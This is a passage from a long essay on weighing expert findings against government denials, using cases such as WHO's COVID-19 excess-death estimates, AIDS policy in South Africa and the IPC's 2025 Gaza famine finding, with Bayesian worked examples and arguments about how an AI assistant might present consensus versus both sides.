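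These figures measure different things. Excess deaths include people who died of other illnesses because hospitals were full, so they could exceed the official toll even if India had recorded every COVID-19 death. But India disputed the estimate itself, calling WHO's method "statistically unsound" and citing its own registration data, published two days earlier, which showed 474,806 more deaths in 2020 than in 2019. WHO's estimate for 2020 was 830,000, according to *India wrangles with WHO over COVID-19 death figures*.

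That was a reasonable objection to the 2020 figure. But WHO attributed the other 3.9 million deaths to 2021, when the Delta variant spread through India, and the government did not release its data for that year until May 2025. Registered deaths rose from 7.64 million in 2019 to 8.12 million in 2020 and 10.22 million in 2021. That is about 3.1 million more deaths over the two pandemic years than if deaths had stayed at the 2019 level.

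Gupta and Banaji (2025), in *Will the Government Finally Acknowledge the Scale of India's Covid-19 Tragedy?*, concluded from this data that more than 4 million extra people had died, after adjusting for unregistered deaths. *India's True COVID-19 Death Toll in 2021* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 2.3 million for 2021 alone, about seven times the COVID-19 deaths reported that year. If the lower figure is right, WHO's estimate for 2021 was more than a million too high.

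More data can narrow this gap but not close it. The Wire Science explained that researchers have to estimate how many people would have died without a pandemic and, in India, how many deaths went unregistered. Registration had been improving for years, so part of the rise may reflect better record-keeping, but that can hardly explain an extra 2.1 million registrations in a single year. WHO's exact number is still uncertain, but the official toll was clearly far too low as a measure of the pandemic's effect on deaths.

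After outside analysts suggested that Peru was missing well over half its COVID-19 deaths, the government reviewed its medical and death records. In May 2021 it published a new toll close to the outside estimate, according to BuzzFeed News' *The WHO Has Nearly Tripled Its Estimate Of The Pandemic's Death Toll*.

### The German and Swedish estimates

WHO made a clear mistake in the same set of estimates. It initially put Germany's excess deaths at 195,000, which gave it a higher rate than Britain, and German and other statisticians found this implausible. Jon Wakefield of the University of Washington, who led the modelling, soon acknowledged the problem, and by early June his team had cut the German figure by 37 percent and raised Sweden's by 19 percent, according to Nature's *COVID death tolls* (2022).

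The problem was the baseline, the number of Germans expected to die in normal times. The team estimated it by fitting a spline, a flexible curve, to deaths in earlier years and extending the curve forward. Fewer people had died in 2019 than in 2018, and the curve continued this dip as if it were a trend, which made the expected number of deaths too low and the excess too high.

A small error in expected deaths causes a much larger error, proportionally, in excess deaths. Germany recorded about 2.01 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. An excess of 195,000 implies about 1.81 million expected deaths, and the corrected excess of 122,000 implies about 1.89 million. Raising the expected deaths by only 4 percent reduced the excess by more than a third.

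The case also suggests that a useful objection uses data to identify a specific error. Germany has nearly complete death records, so critics could calculate the correct total and show WHO's team where the curve was wrong.

### AIDS in South Africa

Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, doubted that HIV causes AIDS. In 2000 he appointed an advisory panel that included several scientists who rejected the link. That July, more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration saying the evidence for the link was "clear-cut". WHO and UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, treated the question as settled.

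Mbeki's doubts affected treatment. A 1999 trial in Uganda had found that giving the drug nevirapine once to a mother in labour and once to her baby cut HIV transmission by nearly half. The manufacturer offered it free to developing countries for five years, but South Africa's government restricted it to a few pilot sites and argued that it might be toxic or cause drug resistance. Resistance was a real concern, and doctors later moved to better drug combinations, but it was no reason to give most infected mothers nothing. The Constitutional Court ordered the government to make nevirapine more widely available in July 2002, and a national treatment programme began in 2004.

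In a 2008 study, *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues compared the number of people South Africa treated from 2000 to 2005 with the number it could reasonably have treated. By 2005 the drugs reached about 23 percent of those who needed them, compared with 85 percent in Botswana and 71 percent in Namibia. The researchers assumed that South Africa could have reached 50 percent. On that assumption, more than 330,000 people died and about 35,000 babies were born with HIV because of the delay.

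The estimate depends on the 50 percent figure. South Africa had far more patients than its neighbours, and some would have gone untreated under any president. But Nicoli Nattrass, an economist at the University of Cape Town, got a similar result from a different comparison. She estimated that about 343,000 deaths would have been prevented between 1999 and 2007 if the whole country had introduced the drugs as quickly as the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy.

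### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

The famous cases are a poor sample of these bodies' work. The IPC made more than 10,000 area assessments between 2017 and 2023, and only two famines occurred in that time, yet most people hear about famine. Journalists also had more reason to write about the glacier error than about the thousands of IPCC statements that nobody disputed. Counting only famous mistakes would therefore understate the bodies' accuracy, and counting every routine finding would overstate it because most of those were easy.

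Few disputes get a clear answer later. India eventually released its data, but nobody surveyed deaths in Gaza City in August 2025. Even a resolved case can be hard to score. WHO was right that millions died in India, but perhaps wrong about how many died in 2021. The IPCC's graded terms are also hard to check, because up to a third of the statements it calls "likely" could turn out false without the IPCC having misjudged anything. To check them properly, researchers would need a large set of graded statements with known outcomes, and many of the IPCC's are about the year 2100.

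The errors also differ in direction and in how long they lasted:

| Error | Direction | Who challenged it | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035 | Too alarming | Reviewers, India's government, glaciologists | Nearly three years |
| COVID-19 "not airborne" | Too reassuring | Aerosol scientists and doctors | 13 months for clear public advice |
| Sea-level range that left out faster ice flow | Probably too reassuring | Ice and sea-level researchers | Six years, in the next full report |
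| Germany's excess deaths | Too high | Statisticians | About a month |

This record suggests that some kinds of claim are easily overturned, not that expert bodies always exaggerate. The 2035 date came from one unreviewed source, and the German figure came from a curve extended past its data. WHO treated a lack of evidence as proof in its claim about airborne spread. By contrast, the conclusions that HIV causes AIDS and that greenhouse gases warm the planet rest on many kinds of evidence, so no single mistake could overturn them.

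There is no known success rate for official denials either. India was right about the glacier date and wrong about the scale of its pandemic deaths, and Mbeki was wrong about HIV. Three cases are too few to show how often governments are right, especially since these are famous cases too. But they show that a government can be right on one point and badly wrong on another, so an assistant has to check each claim separately. In April 2020, for example, it could have told a user that WHO said COVID-19 was not airborne, that WHO based this on a lack of reported cases of airborne spread, and that opening a window was an easy precaution in case WHO was wrong.

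## When does an expert finding deserve more weight than a government's denial?

Without a known success rate for either side, a person who can't check the evidence has to choose between an expert body and a government in some other way. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), called this the "novice/2-expert problem". Novices can't test two rival experts against their own opinion, because they don't know enough to have one they can trust. But Goldman, a philosopher, thought they could still choose reasonably, and he listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

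- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' opinions of the two, including their formal qualifications
- the interests and biases of each
- their track records

A novice can often follow part of an argument. Judging whether the IPC's two malnutrition thresholds are equivalent takes a specialist, but a novice can check that its 2021 manual already included both. Novices can also compare how experts respond to each other. If one answers every point and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, although Goldman warned that a practised debater can create the same impression.

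Interests are often easier to check than arguments. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A government that others blame for a famine has a strong interest in denying it. Aid agencies have an interest too, because they raise money from famine appeals, although the study of IPC working groups found an undercount of hungry people. People with an interest in a claim might make it whether or not it was true, but their interest doesn't show that they are wrong.

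### Anderson's criteria

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) proposes that people ask whether a source has the expertise to know, is honest, and responds to its critics. Anyone with a high-school education and web access could apply these criteria, and the Reuters Institute (2026) includes them among its rules of thumb for journalists.

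She ranks expertise on eight levels, from laypeople up to the leaders of a field. Most ministers are near the bottom, whatever their office, but a government can publish the work of someone much higher up, as India did with its paper on the Himalayan glaciers. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and repeated misrepresentation of opponents.

Anderson's third criterion is the most useful for judging denials. In her example, someone says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A palaeontologist lists a series of ancestors of the whale, and the person repeats the claim. Anderson calls this "dialogic irrationality", and a reader can spot it without knowing anything about whales. If the person had answered that two of those animals were reptiles, the answer would have been false, but it would have addressed the palaeontologist's evidence.

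This test doesn't always favour the expert body. Israel's September 2025 report used new calculations to respond to the IPC's defence of its finding, so the report passes even where those calculations are doubtful. The IPCC's chair at the time failed the test by calling India's glacier paper "voodoo science".

Anderson also tells laypeople to look for a consensus in surveys of the research, surveys of experts and reports by leading scientific bodies. She thinks they should suspend judgment until there is one, then accept it even if a handful of scientists dissent. This advice works well for climate change. She cites a 2004 survey of published papers in which 75 percent endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25 percent took no position and none rejected it. The advice works less well for famine, because the Famine Review Committee is small and no large group of independent researchers has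 studied the same children. The IPCC's main conclusions therefore deserve more deference than a single famine classification.

### Should an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

Suppose a body passes all these tests. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in a 2012 book that we should then let its judgment replace our own reasons, a view philosophers call preemption. For example, someone with a good thermometer doesn't average its reading with a guess. According to Baril's review, *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers as authorities in this sense.

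The main argument for preemption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Imagine that the IPC is right in 90 cases out of 100 and that a reader working alone is right in 70. The reader would be right 90 times by always following the IPC. A reader who formed an opinion first and then leaned towards the IPC's would still contradict it sometimes, and in those cases would be wrong more often than the IPC.

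Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats had to predict whether a light would flash red or green. It flashed green 75 percent of the time. The rats always chose green and were right 75 percent of the time. People chose green in about three-quarters of the trials, a strategy that would be right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects preemption, the view that an authority's word should replace all our other reasons for belief. She argues that without those other reasons, we couldn't tell when an authority had said something outrageous. Under preemption, cult members who followed their leader could count as perfectly rational. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree, as WHO and the CDC now do about vaccines and autism. Lackey would treat experts as advisers whose testimony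 is evidence, sometimes very strong, to weigh with everything else.

She also points out that a reader could do better than Raz's policy by following the authority except when it is clearly wrong. In the example, a reader who overruled the IPC only on three obvious mistakes would be right 93 times. But a reader who felt equally sure in nine cases, and was right to overrule it in only three of them, would be right only 87 times. The success of this approach therefore depends on how well people can recognise an expert's mistakes. Hexsel, who defends a limited version of preemption against Lackey, allows disagreement with an authority only in a narrow range of cases.

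### An assistant that has read the evidence

An AI assistant differs somewhat from the novice Goldman had in mind, because it may have read the IPC's manual, the Committee's report and Israel's response, and it can recalculate a death rate in seconds. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between judging an issue and judging the people who disagree about it, and explains that Goldman and his successors recommend judging the people because experts have such an advantage on the issue itself. An assistant can judge both the issue and the people to some extent.

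However, most of what an assistant knows about malnutrition in Gaza comes from the screenings that the Committee used. If the assistant read the tables, concluded that there was a famine and treated this as a second vote alongside the Committee's, it would count the same screenings twice. When experts have already considered everything an assistant knows and are better at interpreting it, the assistant's own reading adds nothing to theirs. Lackey's weighing then gives the same answer as Zagzebski's preemption.

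An assistant has something to add to an expert finding if it has newer data or can demonstrate an error. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) proposes a rule for people deciding whether to trust AI systems, and it works just as well for an assistant deciding whether to trust experts. The rule is to defer by default, unless the question is outside the authority's proven field, the authority shows systematic bias or keeps making errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or one has reasons that the authority probably didn't consider. An assistant that noticed the IPCC's two incompatible sentences about Himalayan glaciers would have had a good reason not to repeat the year 2035.

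An assistant also needs reasons to explain its answer. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on a competent colleague's word. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist hasn't seen the test results and can't answer the patient's questions. A user who hears that there was a famine will probably ask how anyone knows, and it would be a poor answer to say only that the IPC said so.

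### How much a denial should change the answer

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a finding or a denial should change someone's opinion. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

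Here is an example with invented numbers. Before any report, the probability of famine in an area is 0.2, so the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If there is a famine, the IPC has a 0.6 probability of finding it, because it might lack data. If there isn't, the IPC has a 0.05 probability of finding one by mistake. The likelihood ratio of a famine finding is therefore 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 3 and the probability from 0.2 to 0.75.

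The government then denies the finding. Some governments nearly always deny a famine, so let the probability of a denial be 0.9 if the famine is real and 0.98 if it isn't. Other governments usually admit to a real famine, so their probabilities might be 0.3 and 0.95.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| The IPC finds famine | 12 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
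| The IPC finds famine, and a government that nearly always denies famine denies it | 0.92 for the denial | 2.76 | 0.73 |
| The IPC finds famine, and a government that usually admits famine denies it | 0.32 for the denial | 0.95 | 0.49 |

The same denial lowers the probability that the finding is true by about 2 percentage points in one case and 26 in the other. A denial is evidence against a finding only if the government probably wouldn't have made it had the finding been true.

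Governments sometimes admit to famine, as South Sudan's did in February 2017 when it joined UN agencies in announcing one in part of the country. Israel's record looks more like that of a government that nearly always denies such findings. It rejected the IPC's reports in August 2025 and July 2026, even though the July report didn't find famine. Two reports are a small sample, but when a government also rejects milder findings, its rejection of a severe one is weak evidence that the finding is wrong.

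An admission from a government that nearly always denies famine would be much more informative than a denial. In the example, such a government admits to famine with probability 0.1 when there is one and 0.02 when there is not. An admission is therefore five times as likely if the famine is real, and it would raise the probability of famine from 0.75 to 0.94.

The result also depends on the starting numbers. If the probability of famine had been 0.02 before the report, the IPC's finding would have raised it only to 0.20. If the IPC mistakenly found famine in 20 percent of cases where there was none, rather than 5 percent, its finding would have raised the probability from 0.2 to only 0.43. Someone who distrusts the IPC can accept this arithmetic and still doubt the finding, but they should be able to say roughly how often they think it raises false alarms, and why.

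*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) trains language models on questions with two possible answers, using a simplified rule for weighing sources that doesn't include their job titles. If a model has confidence *p* in its answer and an independent source says the opposite, the model should switch only if the source's reliability, *r*, is greater than *p*. Under this rule, a senior expert who is right half the time should have no influence, while an anonymous commenter who is right 90 percent of the time should change the answer of any model that is less than 90 percent sure.

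### Evidence that comes with a denial

A government's evidence needs its own likelihood ratio, separate from that of its denial. Suppose the government that nearly always denies famine, and whose denial therefore tells us almost nothing, also publishes a survey that found few deaths. If such a result has a probability of 0.5 without a famine and 0.1 with one, its likelihood ratio is 0.2, and the probability of famine falls from 0.73 to 0.36, which makes famine less likely than not.

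The survey would be weaker evidence if the government had carried out five surveys and published only the most favourable. If the surveys' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five would find few deaths is 97 percent without a famine and 41 percent with one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.42, and the probability of famine falls only to 0.54. Selecting evidence weakens it in this way whichever side does it, so the hunger survey the Committee chose to discuss for Gaza Governorate deserves less weight than if it had been the only one.

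For Gaza, an assistant should largely ignore the statement "There is no famine" and focus on Israel's tables. Some of Israel's objections, such as the one about the hunger surveys, should lower a reader's confidence in the August 2025 finding. An assistant would also be wrong to dismiss them on the grounds that Israel always denies famine.

### When several confirmations are really one

Suppose two UN agencies repeat the IPC's finding in press releases. Someone who treated the three statements as independent would multiply 12 by 12 by 12, get a likelihood ratio of 1,728, and conclude that the probability of famine was 0.998. If the agencies only passed on the IPC's finding, the probability is still 0.75.

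Goldman used the same rule to show why. Once the IPC has reported a famine, another agency's agreement adds evidence only if the agency is more likely to agree when the IPC is right than when it is wrong. If the agency repeats 95 percent of the IPC's findings whether they are right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, and its agreement adds no evidence. Goldman compared such agencies to a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

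Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general. It has exceptions in practice, because an agency's endorsement adds some weight if the agency checked the report first. The Committee's review of the IPC's first analysis for Gaza was a partial check. It could catch a mistake in the analysts' reasoning, but if screeners had mismeasured children's arms, the Committee and the analysts would both have been wrong.

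Sources can also be partly independent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula for sources whose errors are normally distributed, equally large and correlated. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, *k* sources are worth *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Five agencies are therefore worth only about 1.1 independent agencies if the correlation is 0.9, and about 2.8 if it is 0.2.

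Language models can count the same evidence twice even when they can identify where it comes from. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on papers about a migraine drug. When asked directly which of two papers came from a new trial, the model answered correctly in all ten attempts. But when it had to combine the evidence, it counted a second paper from the original trial as independent support in all five attempts. In two later sets of papers, telling it to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none.

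News articles cause the same problem. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that about 19 percent of 200,000 articles had a near-copy from another outlet. The paper also tested models on false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21 percent of the claims after one report and 90 percent after three identical copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent after three copies, but none when a note identified them all as reprints of one wire story.

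The obvious remedy, telling an assistant to count each source once, can discard good evidence. Shao and colleagues gave models several reports under the same source label and told them to count only the earliest. When the reports had independent errors, this made Claude Opus 5.5's answers less accurate. Two surveys by one organisation can be worth more than one if they use different interviewers and households. An assistant should ask who collected the data and how, rather than count the organisations named.

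### How much evidence is enough?

Even when the probability of famine is 0.73, someone must decide whether that is high enough to call it a famine. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that whether evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis always depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

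If missing a famine is as bad as raising a false alarm, it makes sense to act when the probability is above 0.5, but if missing one is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1. In the example, the probability stays far above 0.1 after either government's denial. So the denial that lowered it to 0.49 would change the most likely answer to "Is there a famine?" but not the case for sending food.

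Critics of this view said that scientists should report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. He was right, but an error of a few percentage points usually does less harm than a wrong yes-or-no answer, and people who know the probability can apply their own view of the costs. The critics' suggestion is therefore good in practice, even if it doesn't remove value judgments completely.

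In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas found similar choices earlier in the scientific process, when researchers choose methods, classify data and interpret results. In animal tests of whether dioxin causes cancer, for example, a laxer standard of statistical significance produces more false alarms and a stricter one misses more real effects. Researchers can't reduce both kinds of error without a better test, such as one with more animals.

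Douglas gives values only an indirect role. People can use them to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence. A minister who fears the consequences of a famine finding therefore has a reason to check it carefully, but that fear is not a reason to think it false.

The IPC's "reasonable evidence" grade reflects a choice about inductive risk. It lets the Committee classify a famine before anyone has properly measured deaths, which makes false alarms more likely and late findings less likely. The 2011 declaration in Somalia came so late that there is a strong case for accepting a higher risk of false alarms. But this is a judgment about which error is worse, and a government could reject it without disputing any of the measurements.

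### Which parts of a finding call for deference?

An assistant should defer most on what the experts measured and how they interpreted it, including the malnutrition rate, whether it exceeds the published threshold, and how strong the evidence is. If the Committee inferred deaths rather than counting them, the assistant should also convey the resulting uncertainty. It should stop deferring when someone demonstrates a specific error or newer evidence replaces the old. It should defer less when signs of political revision suggest that an agency's experts didn't write what it published.

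Thresholds need different treatment because they rest partly on judgment. An assistant that uses "famine" in the IPC's sense has to use the IPC's thresholds, but no measurement shows that famine must begin exactly there. Specialists know which thresholds go with rising deaths, but they also judge when the world should raise the alarm. If a government proposes another threshold, as Israel did for malnutrition, an assistant can explain what would change under it.

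Experts on hunger also know a good deal about its causes. The Committee was well placed to judge how blocked deliveries affect what people eat, so its judgment that the famine was man-made counts as evidence. But it doesn't specialise in the orders, motives and legal tests that determine whether a government intended people to starve or broke the law.

Recommendations deserve the least deference because, as Anderson notes, scientists have no special expertise in value judgments. But a recommendation often contains a prediction, which may deserve a lot of weight. The IPC is well placed to predict, for example, that more people will die unless more food arrives. Whether to accept a ceasefire so that the food can get in remains a policy decision.

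### Does deferring to experts bypass democracy?

The Famine Review Committee is not elected. If assistants with hundreds of millions of users give its findings more weight than an elected government's statements, they might seem to take a decision away from the voters' representatives.

But while an election gives a government the authority to decide what to do, it doesn't improve the government's information about a death rate or make a false denial less likely. Voters also need facts from outside the government to judge how well it has done. Anderson argues that relying on experts is compatible with democracy as long as citizens can work out whom to trust, and her criteria are meant to help them do that. The objection is weaker still in the famine cases, because the people going hungry had not elected the governments that denied the famine. Gaza's residents can't vote in Israeli elections,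 and Sudan's army seized power in a coup in 2021.

The objection has more force on inductive risk. When a committee decides how much evidence is enough, it makes a value judgment on behalf of people who might have chosen differently. An assistant can reduce this problem by stating the threshold and the grade of evidence along with the label, so that users can see where the committee judged which errors would do more harm. Governments can also change the rules openly by arguing for different thresholds within the IPC, voting at the World Health Assembly, or requiring stronger evidence before they spend their own aid budgets.

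Anderson worries more about whether people will use the criteria at all. Many Americans could easily have checked the scientific consensus on climate change but rejected it anyway. She blames irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with their values. Announcing only the experts' conclusion won't do much to persuade someone who already distrusts them, but an assistant can at least show who did the measuring, what the government said in reply, and whether anyone answered that reply.

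## Should an assistant present both sides or state the consensus?

After weighing a finding against a denial, an assistant still has to decide how much of that weighing to show. This section considers four ways to answer the question "Was there famine in Gaza City in August 2025?"

Both sides:

> The IPC, a UN-backed hunger monitor, reported famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, citing extreme hunger, malnutrition and deaths. Israel denies there was a famine and says the IPC's data were unrepresentative and food deliveries were rising.

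Consensus only:

> Yes, there was famine in Gaza City in August 2025.

Consensus with the denial attributed:

> Yes, according to the IPC, the UN-backed partnership that classifies hunger. It found famine in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, between 1 July and 15 August. It called the evidence "reasonable", its weaker grade, because it had to infer the death rate. Israel denies that there was a famine and disputes the IPC's data and methods.

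Claim by claim:

> Famine probably did occur, but the evidence on deaths is weak because nobody surveyed them at the time. The IPC found famine with "reasonable evidence". Israel is right that the IPC's report said too little about a survey that found much less hunger, but wrong that the IPC invented a lower malnutrition threshold for this report. Experts could still argue about whether that threshold suits Gaza. If Israel is right about the open points, the area was in Phase 4, one level below famine, in which people also die of hunger.

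The attributed answer is what the consensus position calls for. The bare "yes" is what's left when someone cuts it to one line.

### False balance in climate reporting

The worry about both-sides answers comes from research on newspapers. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) studied how the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. It sampled 636 of 3,543 news articles, and 340 of the sampled articles dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming.

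| How the article treated human-caused warming | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to both views | 53% |
| Gave both views but emphasised the human contribution | 35% |
| Gave both views but emphasised doubt | 6% |
| Gave only the view that people were contributing | 6% |

As the IPCC grew more confident that people were warming the planet, a reporter could quote a climate scientist and a sceptic accurately and still mislead readers about what most scientists thought. This is false balance, giving two claims similar standing when the evidence for one is much stronger.

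Boykoff and Boykoff thought that the articles in the 35 percent group came closest to the science, and those articles still mentioned that sceptics existed. They resemble the attributed answer in the Gaza example more than the bare "yes", even though the study is sometimes used to argue for leaving the other side out.

In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human contribution, but balanced coverage became dominant from 1990. By then, government officials had overtaken scientists as the people reporters cited most, and a small group of sceptics had become prominent, although the science had not become more doubtful.

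Boykoff and Boykoff were less convincing about policy. They found that 78 percent of articles on what to do about warming gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent action, and they counted this as bias too, because they thought scientists agreed that governments had to act at once. The blog Inkstain (2008) rightly objected that they had confused what the science says with what ought to be done. Whether emissions cuts should be compulsory depends partly on costs and fairness. An assistant that followed Boykoff and Boykoff here would report the IPC's call for a ceasefire as if it were a finding.

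They also counted articles rather than asking readers what they believed. Inkstain's earlier post *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cited the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who had pointed out that most Americans surveyed already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate.

Still, *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) gives a good explanation of how a balanced report could mislead a sensible person. It describes someone who finds an unsigned painting and shows it to two art historians. One thinks it is by a famous artist and the other doesn't. With no reason to trust either expert more, the owner is right to suspend judgment. A reader of a both-sides report reasons the same way, but the reporter may have known of a reason to trust one side more and left it out.

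The both-sides answer about Gaza is more misleading for some claims than for others. The evidence on whether the IPC invented its 15 percent threshold is entirely one-sided. But two surveys of how many households were extremely hungry produced very different results, so presenting both is accurate.

### Weight of evidence and due weight

Journalists had a decent reason for adopting balance, because they rarely know enough to say who is right. Sharon Dunwoody, a journalism professor, made this defense in Nieman Reports' *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting*. But she warned that a reporter who means "the truth is in here somewhere" gives readers the impression that "no one knows what's true".

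As an alternative, Dunwoody suggested that reporters keep quoting both sides but also say where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies. Her example was a 2005 article in *Science* about whether melting ice could shut down a major Atlantic current. It included scientists who still worried about a collapse, but made clear that most experts thought a slowdown was more likely. Dunwoody (2014) repeated the case in *Let's change how we report truth in science journalism* and pointed out that an accurately reported claim can still be false.

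A reporter using this method needs to know only what experts think, which is much easier than knowing the answer. But the method, like Anderson's advice to look for a consensus, suits climate change better than Gaza, where few experts have studied the evidence independently. FEWS NET (2025) also classified famine in Gaza Governorate, but jointly with the IPC, and the same Famine Review Committee checked the result. An assistant that wrote "experts agree there was famine" would be presenting one small committee's judgment as the view of a whole profession.

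Wikipedia has moved in a similar direction. An early version of its neutral point of view policy told editors not to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". Under the current "due weight" rule, editors give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources and can leave out the views of tiny minorities, without having to settle who is right. But prominence is a poor guide to a dispute like the one over Gaza. A prime minister who calls a report "an outright lie" will get far more coverage than a table in an appendix, even though the table is better evidence.

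In *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting* (2019), the philosopher Mikkel Gerken thinks the choice between reporting both sides and reporting only the most reliable view is a false dilemma. He proposes that reporters may include opposing claims if they convey how strong the scientific case for each one is and what kind of evidence it rests on. This approach, which he calls "Epistemically Balanced Reporting", doesn't require an article about continental drift to mention the claim that the Earth is flat.

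Under Dunwoody's rule, a reporter can write that "most scientists think the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism," which tells readers what experts believe. Gerken wants reporters to describe the evidence itself, as in "a study of 657,461 Danish children found no more autism among those who had the vaccine," which gives a reader who distrusts scientists something to think about. Of the four answers, the claim-by-claim answer comes closest to this. The attributed answer does it partly, since it gives the grade of evidence and the reason for it, but it doesn't tell the user whether Israel's objections are sound.

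### The case for presenting both sides

An assistant that respects users' judgment should give them more of the evidence, not just each side's position. Many people resent being told what to think, and they are often capable of weighing evidence themselves. The both-sides answer lets them decide, but it leaves out information they need to do so, including the grade of evidence, the dates, and the fact that the IPC replied to Israel's criticisms. An assistant can provide all of this and still give a conclusion, which users are free to reject.

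A more serious worry is that one company could end up settling disputes for a billion people. Suppose ten newspapers each get one story in ten wrong, independently of one another. On average a tenth of readers are misinformed about any given story, just as if everyone relied on a single assistant with the same error rate. But most of the newspapers would get the same story wrong less than once in 6,000 stories, so a reader who compared them could usually spot the mistake. When the assistant is wrong, all its users are misinformed at once. A government that wanted to change the answer would also need to pressure only one company.

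However, a both-sides policy doesn't remove this power. The company still decides which questions have two sides, for example that the famine does and the shape of the Earth doesn't. Few people want it to say that every question does, though the BBC's director of editorial policy came close in 2022 when, as Terzian recounts, he said that even people who think the Earth is flat should expect appropriate representation of their views. Attribution helps more. If the assistant names the IPC, the dates and the grade of evidence, the user can see where the conclusion came from, and an error is easier to trace.

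Experts also make mistakes. An assistant that only repeated what they said would have told people in 2009 that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Including the government's side would have made that answer better, because India's environment ministry had published a paper that disagreed. It would not have helped with WHO's claim that COVID-19 was not airborne, since the main challenge to that came from aerosol scientists. An assistant checking whether a body is wrong should look for the best criticism, whether or not it comes from a government.

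An expert body's fallibility also doesn't make the two sides equally credible. If the body is right nine times in ten, users need to know that it is sometimes wrong, but they will be badly misinformed if they conclude that each finding is as likely to be wrong as right.

Finally, some people distrust the IPC so much that they will stop reading at "Yes". They might accept the same facts from an assistant that began with both positions. Gerken takes this problem seriously, because some researchers think that people take an announcement of consensus as a statement of partisan values, though experiments have produced conflicting results on how often that happens. But a Palestinian user whose children went hungry that summer may feel insulted by an assistant that presents the famine as one of two points of view, and may distrust it as a result. No style will suit every user, and if an assistant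 adjusted its answer to its guess about each user's politics, people would get different accounts of the same event, so it would do better to give everyone the reasons for its answer.

Presenting both sides is also reasonable when nobody has had time to check the claims. The philosopher Mona Simion, whose work Gerken discusses, argues that a reporter who only repeats what each side said usually breaks the normal rules for informing people, but she makes an exception for urgent news. On the afternoon of 22 August 2025, an assistant with two official statements and no time to read the report could do little more than pass both on. By the time the IPC and Israel had published their longer arguments, urgency no longer justified doing only that.

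### The case for stating the consensus

Stating the consensus seems to leave people with more accurate beliefs than presenting both sides, but how much more accurate depends on how good the finding is. One standard way to score beliefs is to take the difference between the probability someone gives a claim and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false), square it, and average over many claims. A lower score is better. Suppose a both-sides answer leaves people at 50–50 and a bare "yes" leaves them certain.

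| Probability that the finding is true | Score at 50–50 | Score if certain | Score with the correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For a finding that is almost certainly true, such as the one on MMR and autism, a bare "yes" loses almost no accuracy, while balance loses a great deal. But the earlier invented example of a famine finding and a routine denial gave a probability of 0.73, at which the bare "yes" scores slightly worse than the coin toss. (The two are equal at 0.75.) Real readers aren't this simple, but the arithmetic shows why a consensus answer about Gaza needs to include the grade of evidence. Including the word "reasonable" and the remark about deaths takes one sentence, and omitting them overstates the IPC's finding.

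A stronger argument against strict balance is that it gives every government a reason to deny famine findings. Suppose two governments face identical findings. One admits the famine, as South Sudan's did in 2017, and the other denies it. An assistant that always presents both sides would report the first famine as a fact and the second as a dispute, so the dishonest government would get a better result just by issuing a press release.

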